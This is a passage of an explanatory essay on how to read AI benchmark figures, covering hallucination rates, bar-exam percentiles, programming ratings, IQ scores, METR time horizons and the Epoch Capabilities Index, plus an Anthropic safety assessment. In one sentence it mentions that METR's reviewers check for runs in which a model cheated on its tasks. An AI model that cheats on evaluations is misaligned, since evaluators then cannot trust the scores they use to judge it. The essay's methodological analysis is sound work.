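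The rate doesn't even prove that A is more inclined to guess. Suppose B also missed the 20 questions that A missed, along with 40 easier ones. B might have guessed on the same 12 of the 20 hard questions as A, and on 12 of the 40 easier ones. A's rate would still be 60% and B's 40%, even though the two models behaved identically on every question that both missed. A tester could make a fairer comparison by using only those questions.

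The rate does have a purpose. A count of wrong answers makes a knowledgeable model look careful even if it never admits ignorance, because it has few chances to be wrong. The hallucination rate shows what a model tends to do when it doesn't have the right answer, and Artificial Analysis publishes it alongside accuracy. Together, the two figures give the number of wrong answers:

wrong answers per 100 questions = hallucination rate × (100 − right answers per 100)

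When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, its net score on the test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was level with Fable 5's. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22 to 24 per 100 questions, while right answers also rose by about two. The hallucination rate alone would suggest a marked decline in reliability.

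A change in the hallucination rate can also match the change in the number of wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes Astra as hallucinating half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the rate fell from 92% to 51%. Astra's accuracy was four points higher, so it had fewer questions to get wrong, and its number of wrong answers also fell by roughly half.

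Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Between the two reports, the firm revised the test by removing questions that had become too easy, correcting others and adding new ones, and it warns against comparing scores across the two editions. Removing questions that a model gets right lowers its accuracy without affecting its hallucination rate, while new questions can change both.

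The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher than Opus 5.5's, but it could still give fewer wrong answers. If Opus got 50% of the questions right, it would give 25 wrong answers per 100, and Astra would give fewer if its accuracy were above about 58%. This is possible, since only Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher accuracy in November. It is much safer to conclude that Astra gives more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon also got half of the questions right, it would give only two wrong answers per 100, and Astra would need an accuracy of about 97% to match it.

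## Comparisons with people: percentiles, IQ figures and task times

Comparing a model with people instead of other models makes its result easier to picture, because most readers have some idea of what a lawyer or a programmer can do but not of what an ECI of 150 means. But the result is still relative, and "human level" is ambiguous unless the people are specified. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, skilled people without training in the subject average about 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while experts average about 81%. A model that scores 60% therefore does much better than the non-experts but much worse than the experts.

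A human benchmark score also depends on how people's results are combined. The human panel for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles has a score of 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle within two tries. The average participant solved about 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and even that figure may overstate their ability. Participants had limited time, earned money for right answers and lost nothing for wrong ones, so they had good reason to skip puzzles that looked hard. A model that scored 80% would do worse than the panel but better than its average member.

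### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the essays. The exam's organizers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure matched a chart of results from the February 2019 Illinois exam.

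Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score lower than first-time takers. The median February score in Illinois was about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez calculated where the same score of 298 would rank in other groups.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
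| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution of first-timers' scores. Martínez assumed a normal curve with a mean of 287.6 and inferred its spread from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, 62% of first-timers scored below GPT-4, and 31% scored below 270, the most common pass mark. So 69 of every 100 first-timers passed, and 31 of those (62 − 31) scored below GPT-4, which is 45% of those who passed. The paper's abstract says 48%, but its tables are consistent with 45%.

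The right comparison group depends on the question. In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez prefers first-time test-takers in general, and people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the simulated exam deny that they overstated its result. In their paper, they mostly compared GPT-4 with the average test-taker, and they stated in a footnote that the percentiles came from one recent sitting. OpenAI left out that detail when it advertised the result as the top 10% of "test takers".

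The 298 is also less certain than it looks. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6% against the original 75.7%. But a prompt that simply asked for an answer to each question lowered accuracy to 70.9%, and one with worked examples raised it to 79.5%. Among people who passed, those two scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The essay marks are weaker evidence because the original researchers graded the essays themselves, without the official scoring guides or the training that bar examiners receive.

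The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice section, so it needed only 112 on the essays to reach 270, and by Martínez's estimates about 96% of first-time test takers score higher than that on the essays. A much harsher grader would have lowered GPT-4's percentile, but it would still have passed.

### Programming ratings

Programming contests can give a model both a rating on the scale used for human contestants and a percentile. In February 2025 OpenAI reported a rating of 2724 for its model o3 on the contest site Codeforces, which put it at the 99.8th percentile of the site's contestants. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported 2029 for its R1 model, higher than 96.3% of contestants.

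o3's rating is 695 points higher than R1's. Under the Elo formula, a contestant with o3's rating would beat one with R1's about 98% of the time. Their percentiles are only 3.5 points apart, which makes the two models look nearly equal. The same percentiles show the gap more clearly when restated as the share of contestants above each model, which was 3.7% for R1 and 0.2% for o3. Near the top of a large pool, reporting how many people are ahead is more useful than reporting how many are behind.

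Codeforces contestants choose to solve short, exactly specified problems under time limits. Many professional programmers have never entered a contest, so o3's 99.8th percentile on the site is its rank among contestants only. o3 would probably have ranked even higher among all programmers on contest problems, because most programmers don't practice them. The contest result doesn't show how o3 would rank at maintaining a large program with unclear requirements.

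A person's rating usually comes from many contests entered under the same rules, while a model's rating depends on a tester's decisions about which past contests to use, how many answers the model may submit and how to count failed attempts. The rating also relies on the same problems being hard for the model and for people, which was far from true for Nemotron-Cascade.

### What goes into an IQ score

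An IQ score begins with a raw score on a set of tasks. The test's publisher has already given the tasks to a large sample of people in each age group, so it can find where the raw score ranks among people of the same age. It then converts the rank to a position on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15z

IQ is 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that matches a person's percentile on a normal curve. If Ana does better than 84% of eleven-year-olds, z is 1 and her IQ is 115. If she gives exactly the same answers at sixteen, she might do better than only 30% of her age group. Then z is −0.52 and her IQ is 92, although she can still solve everything she could before.

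The formula can produce IQ figures that the sample can't support. An IQ of 136 corresponds to about 1 person in 120, so a sample of 2,000 people contains about 16 who score that high. An IQ of 160 corresponds to 1 in about 31,600, so the same sample would probably contain nobody at that level, and the figure would be an extrapolation of the curve.

In April 2025, Tracking AI, a website that gives IQ tests to chatbots, published a score of 136 for o3 on Mensa Norway's online puzzle test. The site converts a model's number of right answers to the IQ a person would get for the same number, and averages several runs. On a second test, which the site had kept off the internet, o3 scored 116. The first score would put a person in the top 1% and the second in roughly the top 14%. o3 may have scored higher on the first test because its training data included the public puzzles or discussions of them,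 though the two tests may also differ in other ways.

Even if the test were perfectly secret, a chatbot's IQ score would lack much of what gives a person's score its meaning. A chatbot has no age group, so its score is calculated by comparison with a human one. Many IQ tests also reward speed and general knowledge, but a company can make a model answer faster by running it on more hardware, and models have read far more than any person in the comparison sample.

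The larger problem is that people infer other abilities from an IQ figure. Psychologists have followed people who took IQ tests and found that those who do well on the puzzles also tend to do well at school and at work. The same correlations may not hold for models, and the four-ability version of the ECI, which includes results from several groups of people, suggests that they don't. In its main results from late summer 2026, the best models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge but still below the experts on abstract puzzles. A person with that profile would be very unusual, and a single IQ would describe them badly too.

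An IQ score of 136 for o3 means only that, on one set of puzzles, it gave as many right answers as a person near the 99th percentile.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR compares models with people by working time instead of rank. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and gave o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50% success rate.

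METR hires people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. METR then runs each model six times on every task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

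The last step is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

This has the same form as the ECI equation, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length would have these chances:

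| Task length for people | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, so the model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. A headline that mentions "two-hour tasks" without the success rate leaves out a large part of the result.

Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from the models' own results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve for each model separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the horizons of the others. This method assumes that difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and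 26 models by allowing the relationship to curve. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models.

### Whose hours they are

A model's time horizon depends on how quickly the people timed on the tasks worked, so it isn't an absolute quantity, even though hours have a true zero and a standard unit. If METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, every task length would have doubled, and so would every model's horizon, without the models being any better. The equation would still predict exactly the same successes, because doubling both the task length and the horizon adds the same amount to both logarithms.

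METR's testers are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are unfamiliar with the particular project. On tasks from maintaining METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and says that its times probably overstate how long an expert who knows the project would need.

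METR also averages only the times of successful attempts, which has the opposite effect. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR's average uses only the two hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one tester and another would raise or lower those horizons by a factor of 2.3.

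The doubling rate of horizons was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all the times by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, but an error that depends on task length does not. If METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short compared with the others, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

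METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the times for the rest, so a time horizon in that range depends heavily on somebody's judgment of how long the work would take.

### METR's warnings and its latest figures

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long the model can work alone. When models finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs the same task done every day may therefore find GPT-5 either completely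 reliable or useless.

METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check most of the results, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It expects horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

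By early 2026, METR had too few hard tasks to measure the best models reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally, but takes the progress seriously because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and for older models by less. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

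METR published a new assessment on November 20, 2026, with much longer, more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

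The models did badly on the parts of the same assessment that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person could probably do either job in less than a week, so neither result fits the idea that the models can do whatever a person can do in a week.

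In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons with figures from AI companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes. The company's agents can complete longer tasks at a lower success rate. OpenAI reported that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

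Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about what AI can do. The internal figures are strong evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of any job one can give a model. They are weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because METR did not measure the horizons in Naam's comparison, which are predicted from models' ECI scores, and the companies' tasks are different and messier. The task times may also be measured differently. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who already know the code, the tenfold gap between METR's engineers and its contractors could account for a good part of the 33.

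### When human time is a useful unit

Cotra considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, and for many decisions it is hard to think of a better one. A manager with a backlog of small software repairs knows roughly how long each would take a freelancer. The manager can use a 50% horizon of two hours to decide which repairs are worth trying, and an 80% horizon to decide which ones need less checking. An ECI value would need a further conversion before it could be used this way. The manager's code and staff will differ from METR's, but the manager can gauge the difference with a few trial repairs.

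The bar exam percentiles are useful in the same way once each is labeled with its comparison group. A law school might want the comparison with first-time test takers, while a client choosing between a lawyer and a chatbot would want the comparison with people who passed. The client would also want the essay result, since the 15th percentile there is a much stronger reason for caution than the 45th percentile for the whole exam.

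Human time becomes harder to interpret as tasks get longer. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra points out that most projects lasting months can be divided up too, though less cleanly. Debugging one fault may take an hour however many people help, but a team can build the separate parts of an online store at the same time. If models could reliably do each part and coordinate the work, they might complete a year-long project even if their time horizon on indivisible tasks were much shorter than a year.

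One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year might then count as a month, while a proof that one mathematician has to think through alone might still count as a year.

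## Whether equal gaps in score are equal gaps in ability

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 is about 24 points above the original GPT-4, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and followed it with GPT-5 after 29 months. Fable 5.2 held the record by November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5's release. If a point represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale, the second advance was as large as the first and took about half as long. But if points near the top represent smaller gains, progress may not have sped up.

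Epoch AI holds that a one-point gain on its index means the same anywhere on the scale, at least in theory. It warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. When the index launched, for example, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI also calls the absolute slope of a trend meaningless, but treats a change in slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

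Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, rejects the idea that equal gaps in score are equal gaps in ability. Its full title says that capabilities "have no good y-axis", meaning no vertical axis on which every step up is the same amount of improvement. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but argues that they can't show by how much. For example, Zinedine Zidane was a better footballer than the average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but football has no unit for comparing those two gaps.

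### The curve sets the gaps

Reading equal ECI gaps as equal gaps in ability requires four assumptions. First, a single number per model explains its benchmark scores. Second, the curve linking ability to score has the same shape on every benchmark, though it may be shifted or stretched. Third, that shape is the logistic curve, σ. Fourth, a gain in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly matches a gain in whatever people mean by ability.

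Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with ability, except where a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard. Scores also tend to follow an S-shape as developers use more computing power. But many curves are S-shaped, and each implies different gaps in ability for the same scores. Suppose three models score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same benchmark. The table shows how far apart they are under three link functions, each in its own units.

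| Link function | Gap from 50% to 90% | Gap from 90% to 99% | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.40 | 1.1 |
| Normal | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| Cauchy (long tails) | 3.08 | 28.74 | 9.3 |

Under the logistic curve, the best model's lead over the second is slightly larger than the second's lead over the third. Under the normal curve it is smaller, and under the Cauchy curve it is nine times as large. The order of the models is the same in every row.

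Test results can rule out some curves, because the same models take harder and easier benchmarks, and a badly wrong curve would give ability gaps on one benchmark that don't fit the scores on another. The Cauchy curve might well fail such a check. The logistic and normal curves are much harder to tell apart, because with suitable units they never differ by more than about one percentage point, and wrong answer keys and lucky guesses can easily cause larger errors.

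Lewis considers the choice between such curves a minor problem. It can change the gap between two neighboring models but hardly affects the overall pattern. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so even a chart of the ranks alone, which omits the size of the gaps, looks much the same.

The more important assumption in the ECI is that every benchmark has the same logistic shape, so that going from 50% to 73% always takes as much extra ability as going from 88% to 95%. Lewis doubts this, and notes that real benchmarks follow an S-shape more or less closely. Without the assumption, a steady rise on the index could mean that AI progress is slowing down while newer benchmarks pick up ever smaller differences, or that it is speeding up while newer benchmarks span ever wider ranges. Researchers can use the fit to tell these cases apart only because it assumes a common shape.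 Statisticians can drop that assumption by using Mokken scaling, but it gives only the order of the test-takers.

### Lord's rescaling and Michell's question

Psychologists debated this question long before anyone rated AI models. Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, pointed out that one can stretch or squeeze an ability scale unevenly, adjust the curves relating ability to the chance of answering each item correctly to match, and get the same predictions.

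The Rasch model gives an easy example. Take four test-takers with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Raising e to each of those powers gives strengths of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. If the items' difficulties get the same treatment, the Rasch formula becomes

P(correct answer) = strength / (strength + difficulty)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Both versions predict the same chance of success for every test-taker on every item. The four people are evenly spaced on the ability scale, but on the strength scale each gap is 2.7 times the one before. No test result can show which spacing is right.

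Shifting the zero or changing the unit, as Epoch AI does with its two anchors, keeps equal gaps equal. Lord's rescaling doesn't, so it is a much more serious problem for claims about the size of an improvement.

One reply to Lord is that we can prefer the scale that makes the description simplest, much as physicists prefer clocks by which a pendulum swings at a steady rate. On the ability scale, every Rasch item has the same curve and only its position changes, while on most other scales the curves would differ in complicated ways. That is a good reason to use the logistic scale for predictions, but it doesn't show that a person who moves from 0 to 1 has gained as much mathematical ability as one who moves from 2 to 3.

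Since the 1990s, the Australian psychologist Joel Michell has asked the more basic question of whether abilities have amounts at all. Some things can be ordered without being quantities. An employer can rank job applicants, for example, without supposing that the first exceeds the second by some number of units. Michell complains that psychologists assume abilities are quantities and go straight to measuring them. That assumption is a claim about the world that needs its own test, and fitting a model that assigns numbers to people doesn't test it.

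Michell also found that the Rasch model has an awkward feature: it can measure gaps in ability only if test-takers are inconsistent. If each one always solved the items below their ability and always failed the ones above, the results would show only how they ranked. The model estimates the size of these gaps from how often people fail items they could have solved.

The same thing happens when testers reduce the randomness in an AI model's answers. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly and another has a 73% chance, which puts them one Rasch unit apart. A tester then runs each model three times and counts the majority result. If the attempts are independent, the weaker model stays at 50% and the stronger one rises to 82%. The gap grows to 1.5 units, even though the models and the item are the same.

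### When every item has the same slope

Rasch's model gives a gap one definite meaning. Because all items have the same slope, a lead of one unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7 on every item, easy or hard. Comparing two people on any selection of the items should therefore give the same result, apart from chance. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Elo ratings also have it if the model fits, since a lead of 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by 1.78 against every opponent.

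The ECI allows a different slope for each benchmark, so the same gap in score can have different effects on different benchmarks. Ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. On either benchmark, the factor is the same whether the model starts at 100 or at 140, and in that sense Epoch AI is right that ten points are worth the same everywhere on the scale.

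It is hard to tell whether equal gaps in score are equal gaps in ability because people judge weak and strong models on different benchmarks. A rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI moves the expected score on WinoGrande, an older commonsense test, from about 63% to 73%. A rise from 140 to 150 adds only about three points there, because WinoGrande is nearly solved by then, but takes the expected score on ARC-AGI from about 25% to 72%. The later advance therefore looks far more impressive to anyone who judges each advance by the test that was informative at the time.

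Lewis suggests that someone could build an index only from benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. This would be hard because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that slopes varied about tenfold within every safety benchmark they examined. The index would also still depend on the fourth assumption. If one pupil gets six of ten questions right and another gets four, their odds are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the first pupil's odds are 2.25 times the second's. That ratio describes exactly how they did on those questions but is only a rough measure of their knowledge, so nobody concludes that the first pupil is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

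Score and ability are closer in games, since being good at chess mostly means winning at chess, but Lewis hesitates to equate them even there. The best programs practically never lose to a person, so their results against people set no upper limit on the rating gap. They owe much of that record to avoiding clear mistakes, which is only part of what people admire in a chess player.

### Time horizon as a scale of ability

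Minutes have a true zero and a fixed unit, but measuring a model's time horizon in minutes doesn't make its ability proportional to that horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes at a 50% success rate, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them would be a larger advance than all the earlier progress in AI, from no ability at all up to Opus 4.5.

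Some of this comes from measurement error. The 719-minute estimate is very uncertain, and it was about 14.5 hours before METR's March correction, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Lewis calculates that at an 80% success rate, the step was only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But the same problem appears with better-measured models. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier gains combined, at both success rates, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This happens with any quantity that keeps doubling quickly, because a step that more than doubles it exceeds the whole previous total.

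Counting doublings gives a more believable picture. The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings. According to Globaia, METR's series begins in 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, about 13 doublings below Opus 4.5. By this measure, the update was about a tenth as large as the progress of the previous six years. METR's own model also supports counting doublings, since the ability in its equation is the logarithm of the horizon.

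Lewis argues that the logarithm is the better scale because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, and a more able person finishes any task in some constant fraction of that time. An adult recalls 7 × 8 much faster than a child who hasn't memorized it can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks for an exam problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves far more quickly. Studies of response times in psychology fit this pattern. So does METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors on maintenance tasks, though few people would call them ten times as able. On this account, an exponential rise in horizons reflects how people slow down on hard tasks as much as it reflects AI.

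Lewis takes seriously the suggestion that an AI that handles tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful, since employers pay for work by the hour, but finds the link too loose. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five, the estimated effect of AI on software developers' speed in METR's studies went from around −20% to around +20%, with many caveats. Meanwhile, developers changed how they worked far more than the smooth rise in horizons would suggest.

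The ECI and the time horizon can't both be proportional to ability. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from ECI-style ability to the logarithm of the horizon accounts for 85% of its variation. Their formula is

time horizon = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

so that each fixed step in ability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. A gain of ten ECI points means roughly two doublings, which could take a model from one minute to four or from one hour to four. By the ECI those advances are equal, and in minutes the second is 60 times as large. A chart of the ECI shows a nearly straight line and a chart of horizons shows an explosive curve, though both describe much the same models getting better at much the same kinds of task.

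### Why speed needs equal gaps

Saying that AI is improving faster requires comparing different parts of the scale. If models went from level A to level B last year and from B to C this year, progress sped up only when the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B.

Comparing two developers over the same range of scores is easier. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, OpenAI went from 125.8 with GPT-4 to 142.3 with o1 in 21 months. DeepSeek started later and covered almost the same range, from 125.5 to 141.7, in less than 13 months. The estimates for the older models are uncertain by several points, but no stretching or squeezing of the scale could reverse the comparison. It shows that a follower can move faster than a leader did, but not whether the leaders themselves have sped up.

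Schools have the same problem when they put tests for different ages on one scale to measure how much children learn each year. Depending on the statistical method, older children's progress seems to slow down or speed up, and testing experts have found little that could settle which result is right. Lewis calls this the closest human counterpart of the ECI, but adds that the school tests have much better data, with hundreds of items and thousands of test-takers.

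### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same change on their own scale, from 0.352 units a year before that month to 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. The change came a few months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI gives a rise of 14 points a year for the period after the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

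Ho and colleagues' statistical method can detect an acceleration where there is none. In their tests on simulated data with no acceleration, it did so 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time when scores were noisy or the period was short. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and looking for other evidence. There is also little data from before 2023, which makes the earlier slope less certain.

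Even a real change in slope depends on the scale. The best score was about 127 in April 2024. If we leave scores below 127 alone but multiply each higher score's distance above 127 by 8/15, GPT-5 drops from 150 to about 139, the models stay in the same order, and the best score rises at a steady 8 points a year throughout. By Lord's argument, the rescaled version can make the same predictions, provided that every benchmark's curve bends at 127. Defenders of the ECI can fairly ask why dozens of different tests would all bend at the same place.

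Lewis answers that the tests changed at about that time. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do well. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones, or about twice as steep when Lewis removes the fit's penalty on large values. If the newer benchmarks tilt the index toward reasoning, a model that improves mainly at reasoning will seem to have improved in general.

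Steeper slopes alone can't produce an acceleration, because the ECI accounts for them. If a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score on a steep benchmark, the model's ECI rises only a little. Rescaling the index so that old and new benchmarks had equal slopes would make the acceleration larger. Each point above 127 would count for about 1.5, and the rise after April 2024 would be about 2.8 times as fast as before. In 1975, Lord noticed that harder items similarly had steeper slopes, and showed that a different scale would remove the pattern. Lewis's explanation therefore depends on the claim that the newer benchmarks measure a different mix of abilities. That is plausible, since the four-ability version of the ECI separates abstract puzzles and long tasks from older question-answering tests, but it needs evidence beyond the slopes.

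The argument is stronger for time horizons, because METR's equation uses a single slope for each model across all tasks. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single steps that take people seconds, and most of the rest are much longer. If a model must get 20 such steps right to complete a long task, raising its success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task from 36% to 82%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look much faster once models reached the longer tasks, and Lewis finds that the trend turns upward at about that point.

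An experiment by Lewis supports this reading. Lewis edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on all the short tasks it had failed, yet its time horizon fell by about 25%. One slope couldn't describe both the short tasks and the longer ones, so the extra successes made the whole fitted curve steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's horizons sped up for the same reason, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

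### Epoch AI's cross-checks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had looked for the acceleration in other data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later models from earlier ones. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks built from individual questions, and an index of the tasks in WeirdML.

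The first three of these sped up. Two separate straight lines fitted them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate. Because companies that release models more often can seem to progress faster, it also repeated the analysis in four ways, for example by interpolating between releases, and its conclusions held each time.

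WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual rules may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training models for those conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

Lewis interprets the same results differently. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope and the same kind of task throughout, so if changes in the tests caused the acceleration elsewhere, one would not expect to see it in WeirdML. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the later ones, and the upward turn seems smaller than in the ECI. Lewis admits that seeing a pattern in the mathematics index may be wishful thinking.

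The two explanations partly overlap. Epoch AI warns that the three measures lean toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Progress on these checkable tasks very probably did speed up in 2024, since several methods show it and a new way of training had just appeared. Whether AI as a whole improved twice as fast depends on both the scale and how much weight those tasks deserve.

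### Anthropic's index in a safety assessment

In April 2026 Anthropic used a ratio of slopes to help decide whether a model was dangerous. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. Earlier the company had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) judged that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report didn't support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and added that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of the research itself.

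Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a direct measure of progress, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic used Epoch AI's method and added its own tests. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests link the two sets of data, so AECI and ECI values aren't comparable.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the best version of each of its models that had set a new record. It fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. It repeated this with the break point at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Depending on the break point, progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast. With so few models on the line, moving the break point by one release changes the estimate that much.

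Most of the available benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its position on the scale uncertain. The choice of link function also matters most for such a model, because much of its rating comes from scores near 100%. In that range, even the logistic and normal curves differ on which of two gaps is larger. Anthropic doesn't report trying another curve.

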